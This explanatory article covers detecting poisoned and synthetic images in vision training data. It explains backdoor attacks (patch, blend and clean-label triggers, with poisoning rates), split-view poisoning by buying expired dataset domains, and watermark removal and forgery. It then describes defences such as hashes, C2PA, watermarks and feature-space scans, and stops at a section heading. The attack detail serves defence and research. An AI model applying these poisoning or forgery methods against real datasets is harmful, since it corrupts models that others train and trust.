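# Detecting poisoned and synthetic images in training data and at inference

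## What poisoned and synthetic images are, and where they can be caught

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. In image recognition, the examples are labeled pictures, and a poisoned image is one that an attacker has added to the training set, or changed there, for that purpose. Training sets are vulnerable because most teams download images in bulk or reuse a collection that strangers compiled, and nobody can check millions of pictures by hand.

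Bulk collection also brings in synthetic images, which are made entirely by generative models. These programs produce new images, often from a written description. A team that wants photographs of real streets may find that some of the images it collected are synthetic. Whether that matters depends on what the dataset is for. Poisoned images are harder to understand, and explaining them starts with how a model learns.

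### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers (3,072 of them for a colour image 32 pixels square), computes a probability for each possible class, and picks the class with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. During training, a program runs each labelled image through the classifier, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this distance, called the loss. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines the goal as finding the weights θ that minimise Σ L(F(xᵢ; θ), zᵢ), where xᵢ is an image, zᵢ its label, F the classifier and L the loss. The program goes through the whole training set many times, and the developer then measures accuracy on images held back from training.

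This training procedure does not check whether labels are true. If someone labels a picture of a frog "airplane", the loss falls when the model outputs "airplane" for that picture. The model can also lower the loss by using any pattern in the pictures that predicts the labels, whether or not the pattern relates to the subject.

### One backdoor from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. It is small and simple by current standards, but much of the evidence on poisoning comes from sets like it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a far larger collection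 of photographs.

Suppose an attacker can alter 500 of the 50,000 training images and wants the model to answer "airplane" on demand. The attacker picks 500 images that don't show airplanes, adds a white square three pixels wide to the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests this method with a larger share of poisoned images. The developer doesn't notice the changes and trains the model as usual.

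The 500 altered pictures show frogs, trucks and cats, but all have the white square and the label "airplane", so weights that map the square to "airplane" lower the loss on all of them at once. The model still learns ordinary recognition from the other 49,500 images, and because those images lack the square, learning one task hardly interferes with learning the other. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, describe the result as a model that has learned two tasks, the intended one and a shortcut from the pattern to the attacker's answer. The shortcut is a backdoor, meaning a behaviour learned from poisoned images that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger, here the white square.

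Two numbers describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 500 out of 50,000 images, or 1%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. To measure it, researchers stamp the square on test images from the other nine classes and count how many the model labels "airplane". They leave out real airplanes because the model would label those "airplane" even without the attack.

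Backdoors can work reliably with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images, at poisoning rates both below and above 1%. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), a three-by-three patch on 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, gave an attack success rate of 99.92%. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 91.59%, against 91.61% for models trained on clean data. At a rate of 5%, Zhao and Wressnegger measured 94.53% accuracy with a patch backdoor and 94.64% without poison, a gap smaller than the spread between their training runs. Every attack they tried produced the attacker's answer at least 95% of the time.

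A developer who tests a backdoored model only on ordinary images therefore has no reason to suspect it. Gu and colleagues pointed this out when they introduced the patch backdoor. The error rate of their poisoned digit classifiers on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an unpoisoned model. They also built a traffic-sign detector that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a small sticker. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note. Their attacker was a contractor with full control of the training, but in the later CIFAR-10 patch experiments the attacker only had to alter the data.

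### Kinds of poison and kinds of trigger

The frog labelled "airplane" is a dirty-label poison, meaning that the attacker has changed its label. Anyone who looks at the picture and its label together can see that the label is wrong.

A clean-label poison keeps a label that is correct for what the image shows. In the running example, the attacker would add the trigger only to pictures of actual airplanes. This is harder to make work because a model can already recognise those pictures by their wings and so relies little on the square. Some attackers therefore weaken the natural cues. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, describe an attack called LC that does this with adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes computed to mislead a network. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, LC reached a success rate of 88.52% with 5% of the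 training set poisoned, fifty times the rate that the plain patch needed. However, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, mentions a clean-label attack called Narcissus that succeeds at very small poisoning rates.

Clean-label poisons are all in one class, so some authors report the percentage of that class poisoned rather than the percentage of the whole dataset. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 this way means poisoning 10% of the target class. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which percentage each one uses.

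A triggerless poison is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered test image. The usual method relies on an image's features, the vector of numbers that a network computes for it at an inner layer. Images with similar features tend to get the same answer. The attacker prepares pictures that look like ordinary dogs and are labeled "dog", but have nearly the same features as one particular photograph of a cat. A model trained on them tends to classify that cat as a dog. Abbasi and colleagues call this feature collision and group it with clean-label attacks, since the labels are correct. Unlike a backdoor, it targets only one photograph and gives the attacker no pattern to add to other images.

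Backdoor triggers themselves vary a good deal.

- A patch is a small opaque pattern, such as a white square or a sticker.
- A blend is a faint overlay. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives the overlay a weight of 0.2, so that the original picture dominates.
- A warp bends the whole image smoothly, too slightly for a viewer to notice.
- A frequency change alters the coarse and fine waves into which one can decompose a picture, which spreads a weak signal over many pixels.
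- A per-image pattern is a faint signal computed afresh for each picture, so that no two poisons carry the same one.

An attacker can also use an attribute that occurs naturally, such as a pair of glasses on a face.

Fainter triggers tend to require more poisoned images. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* used roughly the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack succeeded about 90% of the time. That rate was 0.1% for the patch and 5% for both the blend and the warp. In return, the attacker can get a trigger that is harder to defend against. Abbasi and colleagues judge that many older defences work against a patch that recurs from image to image but struggle when the trigger differs in each image.

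### Why a synthetic image is a different problem

An image is synthetic because of how it was made, but poisoned because of what someone intended it to do in the training set. Most synthetic images are not hostile. People make them for articles, advertising or fun, and web crawlers collect them along with everything else. Some developers deliberately add synthetic images to enlarge a small training set, a practice called generative data augmentation.

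An image can be both synthetic and poisoned. Abbasi and colleagues note that generative models produce some clean-label poisons, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies backdoors in that setting. Detecting one property does not show whether the image also has the other.

This is because the checks look for different traces. A detector of synthetic images usually takes one file at a time and searches its pixels for statistical marks left by a generator. It would pass the frog with the white square, which is a camera photograph except for nine pixels. A scan for poisons mostly compares images with one another, often through the features of a model trained on them. A white corner and a wrong label on one frog might be an accident, but the scan can find a pattern when 500 pictures share the same corner and the same wrong label. It would miss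 a generated picture of an airplane that has a correct label and no trigger.

### Where a check can run

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public test bed with 20 attacks and 32 defences, groups the defences by when they act: before training, during it, after it or at inference, when a deployed model receives new images. Data collection comes before all four stages. The signs a defender can look for depend on what is visible at each stage.

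| Point | What the defender can see | What a check can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web addresses, files, metadata, any record of origin | Files that differ from the listed version; missing or broken records |
| Before training | All images and labels together; features from a trial model | Groups that stand apart from the rest of their class; a generator's marks |
| During training | The loss and the model's answer for every image, pass by pass | Images that the model learns unusually fast or slowly |
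| Inference | One incoming image and the model's response to it | Signs of a trigger; a generator's marks |

A defender can check images at collection without a model and stop bad files before they enter the dataset. These checks can catch images that someone planted by buying an expired web domain that a dataset still pointed to. But an accurate record of an image's origin doesn't show that the image is clean, because a contributor can put a genuine signature on a poisoned photograph.

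"Before training" means before training the model that will be deployed. Many scans of this type first train a preliminary model on the suspect data, poison included, because its features can be used to identify the poisoned images. Yang and colleagues do this, then compare each image with a small reference set of hand-checked images, 30 per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10. They delete the images the scan flags and train again from scratch.

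Checks during training exploit how quickly a model learns the shortcut. Zhao and Wressnegger observe that a model becomes confident about poisoned images early, while it is still uncertain about many ordinary ones, and that this difference shrinks towards the end of training. The best time to check is therefore early in training, which people miss if they examine only the finished model or download one that others trained.

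At inference, a defender can act without having seen the training data, and a backdoor works only if its trigger is in the image. But the defender must usually decide quickly and from a single image. A triggerless poison leaves nothing to detect at this stage, because the image the model gets wrong is unaltered.

The remaining option is to inspect or repair the model after training, which some defenders can do even without its training data. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed do this, about a third work during training, and fewer than 5% work before training or combine stages. These methods can reveal or remove a backdoor without identifying which images the developer should delete.

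### How to count a detector's mistakes

Any detector of poisoned or synthetic images can miss a bad image or flag a good one. The true positive rate is the share of bad images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good images it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are bad.

Yang and colleagues tested their scan on a 1% patch backdoor in CIFAR-10, the running example, and report a true positive rate of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 1.02%, averaged over ten runs. In whole images that comes to roughly this:

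| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 491 | 9 | 500 |
| Clean | 505 | 48,995 | 49,500 |
| Total | 996 | 49,004 | 50,000 |

The scan flags 491 of 500 poisoned images, a true positive rate of 98.2%, and 505 of 49,500 clean images, a false positive rate of about 1%. Because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones, only 491 of the 996 flagged images are poisoned, a precision of 49%.

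All three figures depend on a chosen threshold. Most detectors give each image a score and flag those that score above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad images but also flags more good ones. ROC-AUC evaluates the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad image above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

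A detector might give three poisoned images scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four clean images scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1. The poisoned image scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean image, so the ROC-AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. A threshold of 5 would catch two of the three poisoned images and wrongly flag one clean image. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch all three, still with one false alarm, and would not change the ROC-AUC.

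## Checking where images came from: hashes, signed metadata, watermarks and source records

Publishers of very large image datasets usually release a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses. Storing billions of images is expensive, and copyright and privacy concerns limit what a publisher can redistribute. Each team that uses the dataset therefore downloads the images itself, and the images at those addresses can change after publication even though the list stays fixed.

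In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could exploit this. They call the attack split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and those who later download from it get different images from the same address.

### Buying expired domains

When the owner of a domain name stops paying to renew it, anyone can take it over and serve new files from the old web addresses. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and priced the expired ones that were for sale. At registrar prices from July 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M (roughly 40,000 and 75,000 images, respectively) for $60 a year. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05% of the first and 0.10% of the second. Huang, Erfani and colleagues put the price of 0.01% as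 low as $10 in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*.

Older datasets are more exposed. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.71% for LAION-400M. But new datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

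An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To test whether controlling the images is enough, Carlini and colleagues swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it (CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions). With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. Neither attack needed a trigger added to the chosen picture, and both used a small fraction of the images an attacker could have controlled by spending $60 on domains.

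The researchers also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged incoming requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed, and found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. The only match in CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, was a domain owned by a reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no matches in LAION-400M.

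### Stored hashes

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of bits, called its hash. Changing a single pixel produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. To let others detect altered or replaced images, the maintainer publishes the hash h = H(x) of each image x next to its address when compiling the list. A team that later receives a file x′ computes H(x′) and discards the file if H(x′) differs from h.

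After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, but teams have to switch it on. PubFig and FaceScrub, two face datasets, had published hashes earlier, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

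The check stops every substitution made after the maintainer computed the hash, but it also rejects harmless edits. Website owners often compress, crop and resize their pictures, and each of those changes the hash. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had a matching hash. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. Nearly all of those would be false alarms, since the search of CC3M found nothing worse than an advertisement.

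A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly, and COYO-700M comes with such hashes. Using them would keep most of the resized photographs, but Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the stored hash. Their own search suggests another compromise, which is to keep a changed image if its domain has had the same owner throughout. That would still let in images planted by someone who hacked a website instead of buying its domain, and domain records aren't fully reliable. Two CC3M domains seemed to have been resold when their registrations had only lapsed.

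A matching hash shows that the image is the one the maintainer saw, but the hash will also match if the image was already poisoned by then. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on Wikipedia, whose text and images feed many datasets. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before an article is copied. The edit stays in the published copy even if a moderator reverts the live page minutes later. They estimate that an attacker could have reached 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring limits on how fast one account can edit. The remedy is to copy articles in random order, or to hold the copy back while moderators work. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

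### Signed metadata

Comparing hashes shows whether an image matches one on a list, and signed metadata records which tool made the image. The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

A camera, editing program or image generator that supports C2PA writes a record of how it made or changed the file. It computes a hash of the image data, adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a private key. An attached certificate identifies the signer, which is usually the company that makes the tool. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature. If somebody altered the image or the record after signing, the check fails.

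A valid signature proves that the key's owner made a statement about this exact file. If the signer is a company that runs an image generator and the record describes the file as generated, the image is almost certainly synthetic. If the signer is a camera maker, the image probably came from a camera, though someone may have photographed a screen.

C2PA records are easily lost because they sit in the file beside the pixels. A program that re-saves an image decodes the pixels and writes a new file, which lacks the record unless the program's developers planned for C2PA. Copying the old record across doesn't help, because the new file's data doesn't match the signed hash. A screenshot captures only the pixels. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways images lose their metadata. Dataset builders also resize images, so they have to read the metadata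 from the original download before their own software removes it.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark avoids this problem because it is in the pixels. In most systems, one neural network, the encoder, hides a message by changing the image too slightly for a viewer to notice, and a second, the decoder, recovers the message. Google DeepMind's SynthID works this way. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), its encoder runs after the generator has finished, so the same watermark works with any generator. Other methods add the mark earlier. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which a generator starts, and Stable Signature adjusts the generator's weights so that all its images carry the mark.

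*AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a detector decides whether an image carries a watermark. StegaStamp, one of the systems tested in the paper, hides a 32-bit string in each image. Its encoder and decoder train together to hide and recover arbitrary strings. For the last two-thirds of training, a program compresses, blurs, brightens or otherwise distorts each marked image before it reaches the decoder, so the pair learns to use a signal that survives these changes. The owner then picks one random string w and puts it in every generated image. To test an image x, the detector decodes a string Dec(x) and flags the image if the number of bits that differ from w, d(w, Dec(x)), is below a threshold τ.

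Guo and colleagues chose the threshold to keep false alarms below one in 10,000 unmarked images. The decoder outputs 32 bits for any image, and on an unmarked one each bit has an even chance of matching a randomly chosen w. Of the 2³² possible strings (about 4.3 billion), 242,825 differ from w in five places or fewer, so requiring at least 27 matching bits gives a false-alarm probability of 0.00006. Accepting 26 would raise it to 0.00027, above the limit.

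This probability is an average over the random choice of w, so the false positive rate for any one string could be higher or lower. In the tests, the false positive rate rounded to zero on all four sets of real images. But at a rate of 0.00006, chance alone would flag about 23,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M. A longer string allows a stricter threshold.

### Watermark detectors against passive detectors

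The alternative to a watermark is a passive detector, a classifier that looks for traces generators unintentionally leave in the pixels. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets, each with a different generator. They wrote the prompts from the captions of real photographs, so the real and synthetic images showed similar things, and tested each detector on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic images.

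On unaltered images, Tree-Ring and both versions of StegaStamp had error rates that round to zero at two decimal places, and Stable Signature was 99% accurate. The best passive detector, DE-FAKE, averaged 96.5% when its training images came from the same generator and photo collection as the test images. When the researchers trained passive detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, average accuracy was 29% lower. UnivCLIP's accuracy fell from 99% to 58%, not far above guessing. Changing the generator did not affect the watermark decoders, because they don't have to learn what any generator's images look like.

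Compression widened the gap. At JPEG quality 40 (lower numbers mean smaller, rougher files), DE-FAKE fell to 88%. Smoothed StegaStamp, which decodes 100 noisy copies of an image and takes the median number of mismatches, stayed at 100%. At quality 20 it still reached 99%, but Tree-Ring dropped to 88% and Stable Signature to 72%. So some watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than others. Guo and colleagues did not test SynthID, and their figures are weak evidence of how it would have done.

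Speed also matters when checking hundreds of millions of images. On one graphics card, StegaStamp took 0.0067 seconds per image, DE-FAKE 0.32 and Tree-Ring 2.17. At those rates, checking LAION-400M would take about a month, four years and 28 years, respectively.

Every synthetic image in the watermark tests carried a watermark, and the tester had the decoder for it. A dataset builder can't assume these conditions hold. Guo and colleagues say that passive detectors remain necessary for images made before watermarks came into use, and for images from public models modified to leave the watermark out.

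### Removal and forgery

An attacker can try to remove a watermark, so that a synthetic image passes as real, or forge one, so that a real image looks synthetic. How well either attack works depends mainly on how much the attacker knows.

Ordinary processing such as compression or blurring never forged a watermark in the tests by Guo and colleagues. It did remove some, as the results for Tree-Ring and Stable Signature at low JPEG quality show. Attackers who could query the detector thousands of times, without seeing inside it, did little better. Their forgeries either failed or visibly damaged the photograph, and Smoothed StegaStamp also held up well against removal. The other watermarks were somewhat weaker, and with enough queries an attacker could remove them at an acceptable cost in image quality. (The researchers left Tree-Ring out of these tests because it was too slow.)

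An attacker with full access to the decoder could make every detector miss all the synthetic images by changing each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of 0.005 made every detector flag all the real images. On a screen with 256 brightness levels, these changes are about 2.5 and 1.3 levels. The passive detectors failed at even smaller changes.

Owners of watermarks therefore have good reason to keep their decoders private. Dataset builders may then have to send their images to a different owner's service for each kind of watermark. OpenAI has a public web page that checks uploaded images for its own watermarks, but it is better suited to single images than to large datasets. Attackers can also query any public checker, although its operator can limit the queries.

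Watermark forgery matters for training data because most teams discard whatever the detector flags. An attacker who can add a false watermark to real photographs can get them deleted, and could target photographs of one subject or from one rival source. Checking whether the flagged images are concentrated in a single class or website, and inspecting some by hand, can help reveal such an attack before anything is deleted.

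### Who marks images now, and what the law requires

OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in supported images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. The metadata holds more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Google developed SynthID and signs up other companies to use it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners but does not specify which of their products carry the watermark.

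Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to add machine-readable marks to generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers them too. Deployers, who use such systems, must tell people when they publish a deepfake. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

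The Act leaves the choice of technique open. A voluntary code, described in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, fills in the details. The law firm Freshfields reads the code as generally calling for at least two layers for images: digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) says that only C2PA meets the code's description of the metadata.

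By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs (European Commission, 2026). Signing commits a company to the code but doesn't establish that a given product marks its images today. Tencent, which publishes a freely downloadable image generator, is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still meet the transparency obligations, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* allows them to use other means if they can show these are equally adequate.

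The law will help dataset builders most with images made from now on. It won't help with synthetic images already on the web, and it can't stop a later upload from stripping the metadata.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 downloaded images are synthetic and half of those still carry a readable mark. Removing the marked images leaves 9,000, of which 1,000 are synthetic. The synthetic share falls from 20% to 11%, and no mark distinguishes the remaining synthetic images from the real ones.

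### Dropping whole sources

When an image has no marks, a builder can still check which website it came from. Tencent did this for its image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0. It started with more than 10 billion images and kept less than 45% after all its filters. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a passive detector that examined single images and a rule that removed every image from sources with a high proportion of synthetic ones. Its data section does not give the cut-off for "high" or any measurement of the rule's effect.

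The reasoning behind such a rule is sound, because a detector that is unreliable on single images can still give a good estimate of the share of synthetic images on a whole website. If the detector has true positive rate t and false positive rate f, and a share s of a site's images is synthetic, it flags a share q = st + (1 − s)f of all the site's images. Solving for s gives s = (q − f)/(t − f). Suppose a mediocre detector with t = 80% and f = 5% is run on two websites with 1,000 images each.

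| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 650 | 80 |
| Estimated synthetic images | 800 | 40 |
| Left after deleting flagged images | 160 synthetic, 190 real | 8 synthetic, 912 real |
| Lost by dropping the site | 200 real | 960 real |

Deleting only the flagged images from site A leaves a set that is 46% synthetic. Dropping the whole site removes all the synthetic images, but also removes 190 more real ones than deleting only the flagged images does. At site B, dropping the site would remove 912 more real images and only eight more synthetic ones. Source-level removal is the better choice when a site is mostly synthetic, the detector misses many of its synthetic images, and its real images are easy to find elsewhere.

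The rule can also go badly wrong, because its estimate assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on every site. If a site with no synthetic images compresses its photographs so heavily that the detector flags 40% of them, the formula gives a synthetic share of 47%. Checking a sample by hand would reveal this. The rule is also a poor fit for sites that host uploads from millions of people, because one domain mixes photographers with users of image generators. On these sites, it makes more sense to judge each account separately. Carlini and colleagues warn more generally that a builder using filters that favour some sources over others should consider their effect on security and data quality. Removing a website may remove the main source of real photographs of some subjects.

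## Scanning a training set through a model's features

A poisoned photograph can come from a reputable website with a correct hash and metadata, so a developer who has checked the sources still has to examine the images themselves. The usual method is to train a trial model on the suspect data, find the images it processes differently from the rest of their class, and delete them before training the final model.

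In most of these scans, the defender runs every training image through the trial model and records the features at an inner layer. They then group the feature vectors by label and look within each label for a subgroup that doesn't belong. In the running example, the label "airplane" covers 5,000 images of real airplanes and 500 images of frogs, trucks and cats, each with a white square in the corner. The defender has to separate the two sets without knowing about the square.

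### Why poisons form a subgroup

The model gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that the model responds to features it associates with the class in a clean image, and to the trigger together with features of the original class in a poisoned one. The inner layers still partly represent the frog with the white square as a frog, because the model also has to recognise ordinary frogs.

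Training then widens the gap, because the loss falls when the inner layers respond strongly to the trigger. A square that covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels can account for much of its feature vector. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports that the paper's scan worked on the later layers of a CIFAR-10 model but not on the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues saw the same on MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned. Clustering the features separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels.

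### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method does the following for each class:

1. Average the feature vectors of all images with that label, and subtract the average from each vector. This centres the class on zero.
2. Find the direction in which the centred vectors spread out most, called the top singular direction, v.
3. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is the image's feature vector and R̄ the class average.
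4. Delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender expects.

Suppose a class has eight images with two features each, and the last two images are poisoned.

| Images | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 and 2 | (1, 2), (1, 4) | (−3, −1), (−3, 1) | 9, 9 |
| Clean 3 and 4 | (2, 2), (2, 4) | (−2, −1), (−2, 1) | 4, 4 |
| Clean 5 and 6 | (3, 2), (3, 4) | (−1, −1), (−1, 1) | 1, 1 |
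| Poisoned 7 and 8 | (10, 3), (10, 3) | (6, 0), (6, 0) | 36, 36 |

The average feature vector is (4, 3). After subtracting it from each image's features, the squares of the first feature add up to 100 and those of the second to 6, so the top direction runs along the first feature. Each image's score is the square of its centred first feature. A defender who expects at most two poisons deletes three images, here both poisons and one of the clean images that scored 9.

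The poisoned images can be detected because they create much of the spread. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned car images to the cat class of CIFAR-10, the top singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second singular value rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The method provably works when the average features of the clean and poisoned images, μ_D and μ_W, are far enough apart. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and σ² an upper limit on how much either group's features vary in any direction. If ‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, the top direction separates the two groups, except for a fraction below ε of each. The guarantee requires a gap of about 7.7σ between the averages at ε = 10%, and 24.5σ at 1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the dependence on ε matters because the required gap grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

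In the CIFAR-10 tests, the method left at most seven of 500 poisoned images in a class with 5,000 clean ones. With 250 poisoned images, it left ten or fewer in most runs but 57 in the worst run, which also had the weakest backdoor, with an attack success rate of 74%. The 57 remaining poisoned images had little effect. The retrained model gave the attacker's answer on 2% of attacked inputs, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

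However, the method deletes many clean images. It needs an upper limit on the number of poisons, and it deletes images from every class because it has no test for which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, it would delete 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images would be clean.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method avoids both problems. It takes features from the last hidden layer and reduces them to ten numbers per image using independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. The 2-means algorithm then splits each class into two groups, assigning each image to the group whose average is nearer.

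The algorithm splits a clean class in two as well, so the defender has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- Train a second model without the group and let it classify the group's images. On MNIST it assigned 90% to 98% of the images in poisoned groups to the class they originally came from. Most images in clean groups got their own label back.
- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while poisons formed a small group of their own.
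- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups fit the data. Poisoned classes usually scored higher than clean ones, but two of the ten scored 0.10 or less, within the range of clean classes.

They judged the first test the most reliable, though it costs an extra round of training. None of this needs a reference set.

The poisons in these experiments made up about a tenth of a class or more. A smaller group has less influence on how 2-means splits the class, so the algorithm may split it by some natural difference instead. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tried clustering on CIFAR-10 classes with 125 to 500 poisons that carried one-pixel triggers. Although they specified which of the two groups to delete from, the retrained models gave the attacker's answer on 33% to 96% of attacked inputs.

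### SPECTRE: allowing for natural spread

Spectral signatures also fail on small groups of poisons, as the eight-image example shows. If the clean images had values of −7 and 13 on the second feature instead of 2 and 4, the squared deviations from the mean would add up to 600, so the top direction would run along that feature. Every clean image would score 100 and both poisons would score 0. The method would delete three clean images and keep the poisons, even though the poisons would be as far from the clean images on the first feature as before.

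Hayase and colleagues found that cleaning CIFAR-10 with spectral signatures made the attack more successful when a class held between about 64 and 256 poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time without any defence and 83% of the time after cleaning, because the method had removed clean images and so raised the poisoned images' share of the class.

SPECTRE corrects for natural spread by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the stretched example, the clean images have standard deviations of 0.82 and 10 on the two features. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation puts the poisons 9.8 units from the clean average and every clean image within 1.6 units of it.

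The defender doesn't know which images are clean, and so can't measure their spread directly. If the defender uses the spread of the whole class instead, the poisons inflate the spread in their own direction, and whitening then shrinks that direction until it looks like any other. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which cleaning with this whitening, or with none, doesn't lower the share of poisons at all.

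SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, an algorithm that recovers the average and covariance (how the features vary, separately and together) of the clean majority even when a small share of the data is corrupt. Such estimators need far more images than features. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and the model computed 4,096 features for each, so SPECTRE first keeps only the k directions with the most spread. Because no fixed k worked for every attack, SPECTRE picks the value that makes the suspected poisons stand out most.

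SPECTRE's final score is a compromise between the squared projection on one direction and the squared distance from the average. The projection finds poisons best when they all lie in that direction, but the distance does better when they are scattered over several. SPECTRE scores a whitened vector h as hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)), where Σ is the covariance of the whitened class and I is the identity matrix. Setting α = 0 gives the squared distance (divided by k), and a very large α gives the squared projection. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout.

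An ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, supports the explanation. One experiment used 250 poisoned images split among three one-pixel triggers, which spreads the signal over several directions. The method removed none of these images without whitening, 119 with ordinary whitening, and 245 with robust whitening. Across 15 settings with pixel and wave-shaped triggers, the attack success rate after retraining with SPECTRE was at most 0.4%.

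SPECTRE also identifies the attacked class by running on every class and selecting the one with the highest average score. It identified the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. It still needs an estimate of how many poisoned images there are.

### SCAn: learning normal variation from all classes

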